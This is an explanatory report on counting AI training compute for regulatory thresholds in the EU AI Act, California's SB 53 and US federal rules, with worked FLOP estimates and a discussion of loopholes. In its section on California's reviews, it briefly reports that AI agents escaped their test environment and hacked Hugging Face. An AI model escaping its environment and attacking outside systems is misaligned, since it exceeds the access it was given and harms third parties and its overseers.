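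A provider whose estimate is below 10²⁵ FLOP has to keep tracking the total, because any later training by the same company counts towards the same model. If pre-training takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and later reinforcement learning makes up 20% of all the training compute, the total is about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the provider has to notify even if the model is already on the market.

In its notification, the provider gives the estimate in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵, and describes how it arrived at that number. The second digit means little, because the Commission accepts an error of 30%.

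Providers can contest the presumption in the same notification, but they bear the burden of proof and must base their case on the model itself. They usually have to show that it is less capable than the most advanced models, which they can support with benchmark results or forecasts. The Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level, and it also considers how far total compute exceeds the threshold. It will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a capable model safe, because the law already requires safeguards for such models. The duties apply while the Commission decides and end only if it accepts the provider's case.

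A modest overestimate therefore does not necessarily subject a provider that notifies to the extra duties. If its model is slightly above 10²⁵ FLOP and lags behind the leading models, the provider can avoid those duties, but it has to prove that they should not apply.

The Commission can also correct an underestimate, because it may designate a model as posing systemic risk whatever the model's FLOP total, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, include training compute "measured in floating point operations or indicated by" other variables. That seems to let the Commission rely on evidence such as hardware time without converting it to FLOP. But it has to know about the model, and a provider that wrongly calculates a total below the threshold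 will not have notified the Commission.

### What a provider has to count

The guidelines define training compute differently for each threshold. For the 10²³ FLOP threshold, a provider counts the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, it counts cumulative training compute, which generally means all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

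The cumulative total covers pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible. This includes data the developer discards, so if a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. A developer who starts from an existing model's weights also adds the compute used to train them.

The Commission lets providers leave out:

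- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave)
- exploratory research and failed experiments in generating data
- the generation of synthetic data that anyone can access
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning
- the training of a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns
- operations repeated to save memory

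The Commission counts synthetic data generation towards training compute, against the advice of Erben and colleagues, who wrote their study for its Joint Research Centre. They recommended excluding the generation of reusable data because a developer can use the same data for several models and because the share that is discarded varies so much. They conceded, however, that the Act's recitals, the explanatory text before its articles, list synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Including it adds the compute for the generated tokens that 6PD leaves out.

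The exclusions are harder to apply to the hardware-based estimate, because a data centre's GPU-hours cover evaluations, failed experiments and auxiliary models along with the final run. If several processes share a chip, its utilisation reading does not show how much each one used. Erben and colleagues warned that a provider might have to run the excluded work on separate chips, and recommended that the definition not exclude specific techniques. The Commission still excluded several, so a provider has to sort its hours by purpose before using the hardware formula.

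### Rules for the calculation

Providers may use any method to estimate training compute if, in their "best judgement", the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must document their assumptions, method and uncertainties.

When a provider uses several types of chip, the annex to the guidelines has it enter their average peak throughput in the hardware-based formula, weighted by the number of chips of each type. This works if all the types achieve the same utilisation. Suppose a cluster has 1,000 H100s running at 40% of their BF16 peak and 1,000 A100s running at 20% of theirs. Together they perform about 458,000 TFLOP/s. The average peak is 650.5 TFLOP/s and the average utilisation is 30%, so the formula gives about 390,000 TFLOP/s, which is 15% too low. To get the right answer, the provider would have to weight utilisation by each type's share of the total peak,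 a step the annex does not mention.

The annex offers the formula 6PD for "large" dense models, in which attention adds little compute. Its test for "large" appears to contain a mistake. A model qualifies if it has significantly more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in its context, the text it processes at once. For a context of 131,000 tokens, one twelfth is about 11,000, so even very small language models, which have millions of parameters, would qualify.

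The Commission probably meant the model's width. P is roughly 12 × layers × width², so under the PaLM method the attention term divided by 6P comes to

sequence length ÷ (6 × width)

A model with a width of 2,048, trained on sequences of 131,000 tokens, would pass the test as written, even though it would spend about ten times as many operations on attention as 6P covers, or about five times if the software skips the unnecessary half of the attention operations. Few developers train mainly on such long texts, so the mistake should rarely matter, but a provider who relied on the test could miss most of a model's compute.

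All operations count equally, whatever their floating-point precision. One FP8 multiplication adds as much to the total as one FP32 multiplication, although the chip finishes it much faster. Erben and colleagues recommended this rule because models trained with the same number of FLOP in different formats differ only marginally in capability. The format therefore doesn't affect the 6PD estimate, but the analyst still needs to know it for the hardware-based estimate, because the chip's peak throughput depends on it. The annex has no instruction for runs that mix formats, the case that produced the threefold discrepancy for DeepSeek-V3.

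### Recomputation and the 30% margin

Repeating the whole forward pass to save memory raises the number of operations executed from 6PD to about 8PD, but the Commission allows providers to report only the 6PD.

A provider using the hardware formula would need to exclude the repeated operations through the utilisation figure. MFU leaves them out and HFU includes them, but the annex specifies only the "average percentage of GPU utilisation". With HFU from chip counters, the provider would report 8PD instead of 6PD. The excess of 2PD is 25% of the reported figure, and the margin is 30%. To stay within it, the true total could be no lower than 5.6PD, so any further overestimate could be only about 7% of 6PD.

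The margin also limits how wrong a provider's guess about utilisation can be. If the other inputs are right, an assumption of 50% stays within the margin only if the run actually achieved between 35% and 65%. That assumption would be just close enough for Llama 3.1 405B, which achieved about 37% over all its reported hours, but not for the average job among the 608 that Pedersen and colleagues examined, which achieved 25%.

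The 30% margin also provides a test when a provider reports two estimates of the same quantity. If both are accurate to within 30%, the higher can be at most 1.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.86, times the lower. A larger gap means that at least one of them is outside the margin. The two methods typically differ by a factor of about 1.4, which is within this limit, but they differ by a factor of three for DeepSeek-V3, which exceeds it.

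### Model B: a utilisation figure that decides the result

Model B generates images, and its developer disclosed 200,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. The Commission assumed a peak of 300 TFLOP/s and a utilisation of 50%:

200,000 × 3,600 × 300 × 10¹² × 0.5 = 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP

It rounded this to 10²³ FLOP. The unrounded figure is 8% above the threshold. At 40% utilisation, the same hours give 8.6 × 10²² FLOP, which is 14% below the threshold. They would reach the threshold at 46% utilisation.

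The Commission gives no reason for choosing 50%. Epoch AI suggests 40% for networks other than language models, such as image generators. At 40%, the result is only 9.0 × 10²² FLOP, even with the A100's data-sheet peak of 312 TFLOP/s instead of 300, so Epoch AI's default would put the model below the threshold. Neither percentage is a measurement, and with a 30% margin around 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP, both answers are acceptable.

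The formula uses the utilisation that the provider achieved or expects to achieve. The Commission assumed 50% in its example because it had only the published hours, so 50% is not an official conversion factor. A provider with its own records would not need to assume a figure.

### Model H: a tenfold gap

Model H is a language model with one billion parameters, and its developer disclosed 370,000 hours on H100s. The Commission used a peak of 989 TFLOP/s and again 50% utilisation to calculate a total of 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, the highest of its eight examples.

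That is hard to reconcile with the model's size. With one billion parameters, 6PD reaches 6.5 × 10²³ only if the developer trained on about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as for any other model on the list.

The description resembles Llama 3.2 1B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. The Commission does not name its examples, so this identification is an inference. If it is right, the model has about 1.23 billion parameters and trained on up to 9 trillion tokens, which gives

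6 × 1.23 × 10⁹ × 9 × 10¹² ≈ 6.6 × 10²² FLOP

This is a tenth of the Commission's figure and below the 10²³ threshold. The chips could have performed at most 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in those hours, so the model's own training would account for only 5% of that maximum.

Low utilisation could explain some of the gap, because small models use smaller matrices and give each chip less work between pauses. But even at 20% utilisation, the bottom of the usual range, the disclosed hours would convert to 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, four times the result of 6PD. Those hours may also include work besides the final run, such as post-training or abandoned attempts. The 6PD formula also omits attention, which accounts for a larger share of compute in narrow models.

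Distillation could explain more. In this method, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigns to each possible next token. The teacher has to process the text as well, at 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, and if it runs on the same chips the GPU-hours include its work. 6PD counts only the student. A teacher with eight billion parameters that processed all 9 trillion tokens would take

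2 × 8 × 10⁹ × 9 × 10¹² ≈ 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP

or more than twice as much as the student's own training. Together they come to 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP and a more plausible utilisation of 16%. A teacher with 70 billion parameters would need 1.3 × 10²⁴ for the same text, almost everything that the chips could deliver in theory, so it could have processed only part of it.

The annex leaves open whether a teacher model's compute counts, a legal question that better chip measurements would not settle. The Commission excludes the compute used to train a parent model but does not mention the compute used to run it during distillation. Erben and colleagues would count the compute for running the teacher but not for training it. In the eight-billion-parameter example, including the running compute is enough to raise the total from 6.6 × 10²² to 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP and put the model over the threshold.

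### The Joint Research Centre study

Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique, and does not require the developer to reveal the model's design or the size of its dataset. To keep the records manageable, they would accept averages for the whole cluster instead of logs for each chip, since some hardware in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs fails about every half hour. These views are their own; the Commission left the choice of method to the provider.

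Models B and H call for caution about that preference. Simplicity is an advantage when the provider has measured utilisation and sorted the hours. For an outsider who has only the published hours, 6PD may be safer if the parameters and tokens are known.

For a developer that reports both estimates, the study's guidance on measurement specifies their harmonic mean, not the geometric mean:

2 × A × B ÷ (A + B)

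The harmonic mean is closer to the lower estimate than the geometric mean is. For DeepSeek-V3, it gives 5.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 5.7 × 10²⁴ for the geometric mean. For Model H, if it is Llama 3.2 1B, it gives 1.2 × 10²³, just above the 10²³ threshold. But an average means little if the two methods counted different work, which would be the case if only the GPU-hours included a teacher model.

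Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence that a provider has not complied. Under this generous limit, a provider could report 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP from the model's design while its hardware records implied 5 × 10²⁵, a ratio of 8.3. Model H's gap of 9.9 would also pass. A regulator could instead ask for an explanation at a factor of two, because two figures that far apart cannot both be within the 30% margin, and allege non-compliance only if the explanation fails.

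The authors acknowledge another weakness in the comparison. The provider supplies the inputs to both formulas, so a provider who wanted to deceive the Commission could choose a number of tokens and a utilisation that were consistent with each other.

### The measurement objection

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in a 2024 paper that compute thresholds are a poor way to regulate AI. One of her objections, as Erben and colleagues restate it, is that the policies do not specify how to measure compute given complications such as quantisation (storing a model's numbers with fewer bits) and newer model designs.

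They reply that hardware-based estimation "remains consistent regardless of model architecture or quantisation choices", and that standard rules can handle the complications of the architecture-based method. They accept that these rules will need regular updates.

The first part of the reply is too strong, because the hardware formula depends on the number format, though not on the model's design. The study itself tells analysts to use the peak for the format in question. The Commission's guidelines, published a year after Hooker's paper, answer the objection better in some respects, since they specify how to treat precision, recomputation and synthetic data. They do not specify how to treat mixed formats or the running of a teacher model.

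Extreme quantisation can make the problem harder. BitNet, for example, stores each parameter in a single bit and replaces most multiplications with operations that use much less energy. Erben and colleagues suggest that its training compute could be as low as 0.16PD instead of 6PD. They divide 6 by 38 because the chip uses about 38 times less energy for BitNet's arithmetic than for the 16-bit equivalent. By this estimate, a run counted as 10²⁵ FLOP would count as 2.6 × 10²³.

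But energy use doesn't measure the number of operations. The chip still has to combine every parameter with every token, and removing all the multiplications while keeping the additions would only halve the count. Scaling the count by energy also conflicts with the rule that every operation counts equally. It would justify a discount for FP8 training over BF16, which neither the Commission nor the study allows.

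BitNet also gives a reason to reconsider whether a law should count "floating-point operations". Chips can also multiply and add integers, and the annex's rule on equal counting refers only to floating-point precision. A developer who trained a large model mostly with integers could argue that few of the operations count toward the Act's threshold, although the model might be just as capable. A threshold that counted operations on any type of number would remove that argument and extend the principle behind the equal-counting rule.

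Under the broader term, a one-bit addition would count as much as a 32-bit multiplication, and someone would have to define a single operation for hardware that combines many steps. These problems already exist in milder form with FP8 and FP32. Since the aim is to identify capable models, counting too broadly seems less harmful than using a unit that developers could avoid by changing how they store numbers.

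### Enforcement and the threshold review

Providers of general-purpose models have had to comply with the rules since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the rules until a year later. Providers have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market in August 2025, which would include both Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict or recall them, and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and the higher of the two applies under the guidelines. The Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

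The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects providers to have already checked whether their models count as general-purpose and whether they pose systemic risk. The office asked providers in the systemic-risk group additional questions about their duties. It has also opened a whistleblower channel, which could help it check reported compute because employees can see whether the hours and token counts in a notification are genuine.

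In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. These steps concern documentation and safety, not a disputed FLOP count, so no public case has yet tested the 30% margin.

The threshold may change before that happens. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to a change. The threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP in the text of 27 July.

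In 2025, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They argued that the present figure would capture older models that probably pose no systemic risk and would occupy evaluators needed for the most advanced ones. Their forecasts for the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ran from 25 to 2,007, which is too wide a range to be much help in estimating the actual workload. However, better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute each year, so a regulator who wanted to track that capability would have to lower the threshold.

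The training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a twofold conversion error is equivalent to about half a year of growth, but if the threshold isn't updated for two years, compute grows 16- to 25-fold in that time. Which models face the extra duties may therefore depend more on when the threshold was last reviewed than on how accurate the formula is.

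## California, New York and Illinois: a FLOP threshold without a conversion method

California's law sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, but contains no formula for calculating the total. Developers have to choose their own method, and the law does not require them to tell the state the result.

New York, with its RAISE Act, and Illinois have also passed laws on the most powerful AI models. According to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank AEI, all three states' laws deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the New York and Illinois laws as similar frameworks inspired by California's. California's wording has had the most influence, but similar frameworks can still count compute differently, so a developer has to check each state's definition.

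### The definition in SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations".

Including integers prevents developers from arguing that training with whole numbers doesn't count, an argument the EU's wording leaves open. Taken literally, though, the phrase is too broad, because it also covers the integer arithmetic chips use to keep track of memory addresses and loops, which neither of the usual formulas for training compute includes. The sensible reading is that only operations on the model's own numbers count, but the law does not specify this.

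The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model and has used or "intends to use" that much compute. The law can therefore apply before a run is finished, so the developer has to forecast its total compute, including reinforcement learning that it may not have planned yet.

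The definition of a developer also seems to protect a small company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model. The original run counts towards the model's total, but the company did not use that compute itself.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish and follow a safety framework. Only these large developers face the law's civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation and can be sought only by the Attorney General.

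### What the law leaves out

SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU's formulas or its 30% margin. The report that accompanies a new model must give the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. The only records developers must keep for five years are the passages they remove from published documents, for example to protect trade secrets.

A developer that undercounts its compute would break the law indirectly, by failing to publish documents it believed were not required. The law excuses a false statement about risk if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for an honest underestimate of total FLOP. The penalty does, however, depend on how serious the violation is.

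The law also does not give the state a second source of evidence, such as a compute provider's rental records. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have placed duties on compute providers and auditors as well as developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. SB 53 and the RAISE Act place duties only on developers. An early version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers dropped that requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly analysis.

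Whistleblowers may not fill the gap either, because SB 53 protects employees who report violations only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineers who run the training cluster are the most likely to know the FLOP total, but many of them may not qualify for this protection. California's general whistleblower law still applies to them.

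### A model near the threshold

Lawyers writing in the National Law Review advise companies to do a "threshold analysis" to find out whether SB 53 applies. For a model near 10²⁶ FLOP, the answer depends on choices the law leaves to the company.

Suppose a dense model has 500 billion parameters and trains on 30 trillion tokens. 6PD gives 9.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and attention adds 5%. In reinforcement learning, the model generates 5 trillion tokens of answers and trains on the best 0.5 trillion. To save memory, the developer repeats every forward pass during pre-training.

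| What the developer counts | Running total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, by 6PD | 9.0 × 10²⁵ |
| + training on the selected answers | 9.2 × 10²⁵ |
| + attention during pre-training | 9.6 × 10²⁵ |
| + generating all the answers | 1.01 × 10²⁶ |
| + repeated forward passes | 1.31 × 10²⁶ |

The developer could defend ending its count at any of several rows. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning, and a model can't learn from answers it hasn't generated, so including the fourth row seems the better reading. Whether to include the last row is less clear. The European Commission excludes repeated operations, but SB 53 refers to the computing power "used" in training, which could include these operations because the chips performed them.

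Without a margin, a model 1% above the threshold has the same legal status as one ten times above it. But developers cannot measure training compute to within 1% when the definition allows results that differ by 40%.

Hardware records would not settle this, because 10²⁶ FLOP takes between 47 million and 140 million GPU-hours on H100s running in BF16, depending on utilisation. The developer can narrow this range with its own measurements, but it must still decide whether to count the repeated passes in its utilisation figure.

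### Borrowing a method

A developer in California could adopt someone else's rules for counting compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) identifies only two public sets: the European Commission's draft guidelines and a 2024 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body formed by major AI companies.

According to Casper and colleagues, the Forum accepts reasonable estimates and leaves out the compute used to produce freely available resources. They agree with both choices. Their main objection is that the Forum's method also leaves out the compute used to train a teacher model, which creates what they call the "distillation loophole". A developer could spend 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on a teacher, use its outputs to train a smaller model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and report only the second figure.

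They give the example of DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek improved with outputs from its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek left R1's training out of V3's widely quoted $6 million cost. Counting a teacher model's compute is difficult in this case because DeepSeek had built R1 on V3's base model, so adding R1's full total to V3's would count the same pre-training twice.

Casper and colleagues propose seven principles of their own. Each would settle something that SB 53 leaves open or handles differently.

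| Principle | Ambiguity or loophole it addresses | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Count all compute the developer spends on the way to the final system | Teacher models, data generation, repeated operations, abandoned branches | Names the original run and later modifications only |
| Leave out existing open resources | Compute that someone else spent and may not have documented | Counts a developer only if it used the compute itself |
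| Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society | A developer might skip safety training to stay below the threshold | No exemption |
| Allow reasonable estimates | Exact figures may not exist, for example for queries to another company's model | No rule on estimates |
| Require itemised reports | Outsiders can't see which assumptions the developer made | No report on compute |
| Set separate thresholds for cost and compute | A developer can lower one by raising the other | Compute only |
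| Update thresholds and standards regularly | Technical change makes both obsolete | Annual review, but only lawmakers can change the definition |

The exemption for open resources needs an exception, because otherwise a developer could publish a half-trained model, download it again and start counting compute from zero. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators still count the compute used for anything the same developer released within, for example, the previous six months.

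Their broad rule on what to count suits hardware records better than the Commission's rule does. If repeated operations and abandoned branches count, the developer has less to subtract from its GPU-hours and can take utilisation straight from the chips' counters. The exemption for safety work makes hardware records harder to use, because training a model to refuse criminal requests uses the same chips as training it to be helpful, and often happens in the same run. They accept that developers may present ordinary improvements as safety work, and would require a justification that an auditor can check.

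The itemised report may be the most useful of the seven for enforcement. The developer in the example above could list all five rows and let the state decide which to count. This wouldn't settle the legal question, but it would make the state aware of it.

### Adding the price of a GPU-hour

SB 1047 would have combined the FLOP threshold with a cost test. According to the California Assembly's summary, the bill covered a model only if training took more than 10²⁶ operations and those operations cost more than $100 million. The developer would have had to calculate the cost from its reasonable assessment of "the average market price of cloud compute at the start of training". Early versions of New York's RAISE Act also had a $100 million test. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes that SB 53 has no cost test.

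A developer that starts from a FLOP count has to convert it into hours and then into dollars:

cost = C ÷ (H × U × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The first step needs an assumed or measured utilisation, and the second also needs a nominal price. The table applies the formula to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, SB 1047's compute threshold, on H100s in BF16, using illustrative prices.

| Price per H100-hour | 20% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 60% utilisation |
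|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | $211 million | $105 million | $70 million |
| $2 | $281 million | $140 million | $94 million |
| $3 | $421 million | $211 million | $140 million |

At $2 an hour, the run meets the cost test at 40% utilisation but not at 60%. The bill would therefore have covered the less efficient developer and exempted the more efficient one, even though both performed the same number of operations.

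The choice of chip also affects the cost. On B300s at 40% utilisation, the same run takes about 31 million hours and costs less than $100 million at any price below $3.24 an hour. "Cloud compute" has no single market price, because the rate depends on the chip, the length of the contract and whether the customer reserves capacity in advance. DeepSeek also had to choose a price when it published V3's cost. It assumed a rental price of $2 per H800-hour, although it had trained the model on its own cluster.

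Fixing the price at the start of training lets a developer work out early whether it is covered, and later price changes don't affect the result. But the test would have become weaker over the years, because each time the price of computation halves, $100 million buys twice as many operations. The final bill would also have raised its dollar amounts each year with inflation, according to ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.

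SB 1047 required a model to exceed both thresholds, so the cost test could only exempt models, and a low estimate of either compute or cost was enough for an exemption. Casper and colleagues would let either threshold trigger the duties. A developer that buys data from human experts may then be covered because of its spending, and one that generates cheap data by machine may be covered because of its compute. Invoices are also easier to audit than operations when a developer pays another company to run a model. But separate thresholds help only if the cost comes from actual spending, because a cost that the developer derives from its own FLOP estimate, as SB 1047's wording allowed, repeats any error in that estimate.

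### California's two reviews

SB 53 came under pressure in 2026 after AI agents run by OpenAI escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. The state decided that the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

On 18 September, Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) listed four subjects: independent inspectors inside AI companies, outside verification of safety documents, a "kill switch", and a wider definition of critical safety incidents. The order did not list the compute threshold.

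It was also absent from the recommendations that the governor's office listed when it released the results on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes mandatory standards, independent testing, emergency shutdown orders and limits on AI that designs its own successors. The standards would apply to "all AI companies". If lawmakers took that phrase literally, the threshold would matter less, but they would probably still need to define which models require independent testing. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, plans to work with the legislature on the recommendations from January, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

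A separate review does cover the threshold. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definition of a frontier model. According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, it must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether people other than the developer can verify the result.

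The current definition does poorly on the last of these criteria. A threshold in GPU-hours would do better, but the law would have to adjust for differences between chips. The department can only advise, and lawmakers removed a power that would have let the Attorney General adjust the law's coverage by regulation, so any change now needs a new law.

### Anthropic's proposal of 10²⁵ FLOP

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish announced that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the state of the art. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement, adds that some models were well below that figure.

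If this is right, most of the year's Claude models are not frontier models under California's SB 53, and Anthropic owes no transparency report for them under that law. McCandlish argued that much recent progress came from better algorithms, so compute is a weaker guide to capability than outsiders assume. He wanted regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a training run.

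Anthropic supported SB 53 and called 10²⁶ FLOP a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

He also blamed the 10²⁶ threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside the law, but that explanation is doubtful. Even for a frontier model, SB 53 requires a report only if the incident involves death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Newsom's order asked for a wider definition of incidents, which suggests that the narrow definition was the main gap.

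David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had objected to the lower threshold on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the threshold would cover much less capable systems, because it is about 100 times lower than the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP of leading models. He also argued that large companies could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

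Whether a lower threshold would burden small companies depends on the rest of the law. Under SB 53, the heavier duties and the penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and Anthropic's proposal also concerns large developers. But if California lowered the threshold for everyone, smaller companies would have to publish reports and disclose incidents. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) raises the same general concern, that an overly broad definition burdens relatively harmless models.

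Sacks's figure of 10²⁷ is difficult to reconcile with McCandlish's statement, unless it refers to other companies' models or Anthropic's largest. Neither claim fits Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*, which puts the threshold "several orders of magnitude" above the current generation of models and concludes that no model meets it. That gap was already wrong for models from 2024. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, was only a factor of 2.6 below the 10²⁶ threshold.

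The lower threshold would also make it easier to classify the most capable models, an advantage neither side raised. An ordinary conversion error can put a model trained with 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the wrong side of a 10²⁶ threshold. The same error is much less likely to misclassify it under a 10²⁵ threshold, which it exceeds by a factor of seven. The doubtful cases would then be smaller models, where a mistake probably matters less.

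### Checking Anthropic's statement from outside

McCandlish didn't give a total for each model or a method of counting. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a later clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning and other post-training. The clarification doesn't cover whether Anthropic counted discarded answers, repeated operations or the training of teacher models.

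The last of these could change whether a model counts as above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from public evidence, suggested in reply to backslashN that one recent Claude model may have learned partly from a larger one. If so, the smaller model could be below 10²⁶ FLOP by the Frontier Model Forum's method and above it by Casper and colleagues' method.

Nesov's attempt to square the statement with earlier estimates shows how little outsiders can establish. Before the announcement, Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 series of Claude models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in FP8. Afterwards Nesov revised several assumptions at once:

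| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format | FP8 | BF16 |
| Hardware, in H100-equivalents | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| 6PD from these values | 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The guesses about the model's size rest partly on the price of using it and the company's likely profit margin. Estimating size from these requires another utilisation figure, for the chips that serve customers, which Nesov lowered from 60–70% to about 40%. Both the original and revised sets of values were plausible enough for an experienced analyst to adopt, yet they give estimates on opposite sides of California's threshold. Nesov chose the revised set to agree with Anthropic, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

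An outsider who knew the hardware and obtained the exact number of GPU-hours from a data centre might still need independent readings from the site to tell whether a model was below the threshold. At 40% utilisation in BF16, 25,000 H100s would need about 85 days, or 51 million GPU-hours, to perform 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The same number of GPU-hours would convert to 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 60% utilisation in BF16, and to 1.5 × 10²⁶ at 40% in FP8.

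*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which Anthropic released on the same day, shows the company's pretraining loss over time, a measure of how well its models predict text before reinforcement learning. Loss can fall through more compute or better algorithms, so to estimate compute from the curve, an outsider would need to know, among other things, how much Anthropic's algorithms have improved. The curve also leaves out reinforcement learning, which SB 53 counts.

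There are some reasons to believe the statement. McCandlish acknowledged that revealing the figures had a competitive downside, and Anthropic used them to argue for a rule that would cover more of its own models. But the word "most" allows exceptions, and without a list of models no single total could prove the statement false. For anyone to check it, Anthropic would have to name the models and publish their active parameter counts, the number of tokens they trained on and generated, and the compute of any teacher models. SB 53 does not require developers to give any of these figures to the public or the state.

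## United States federal rules: thresholds on rated hardware capacity

State laws such as California's set thresholds on the number of operations used in a training run. Several US federal rules have instead set thresholds on the maximum number of operations a set of chips could perform. An official can calculate this maximum from the number of chips and their data sheets, without a utilisation figure, but it is weak evidence of what anyone did with the chips.

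### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, calls it the first "living example" of a compute threshold. The order set one threshold on the number of operations, which the article compares to the distance a car has travelled, and another on the maximum rate at which hardware can perform operations, which is more like the car's top speed.

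The first covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Developers had to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government.

The second threshold applied to computing clusters with a "theoretical maximum computing capacity" of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI, if the machines were in a single data centre and linked by a network faster than 100 Gbit/s (Federal Register, 2023). Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its location and total computing power, whether or not they trained a large model on it.

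The order did not name a number format for its threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Reaching it takes about 101,000 H100s at their BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s, or about 50,500 at their FP8 peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s.

### The reporting rule proposed in 2024

The Commerce Department first collected the information through a survey in January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024) that would require companies to report every quarter on any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months.

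The proposal kept both figures but settled two conventions for measuring compute. A multiplication followed by an addition would count as two operations, and the cluster's maximum would be its speed "without sparsity", which excludes the higher peak that Nvidia lists for matrices with a fixed share of zeros. The table shows how much difference these conventions make.

| Rating convention | H100 peak (trillion operations per second) | H100s needed for 10²⁰ per second |
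|---|---|---|
| BF16, multiply-and-add counted as one | 495 | 202,000 |
| BF16, counted as two | 989 | 101,000 |
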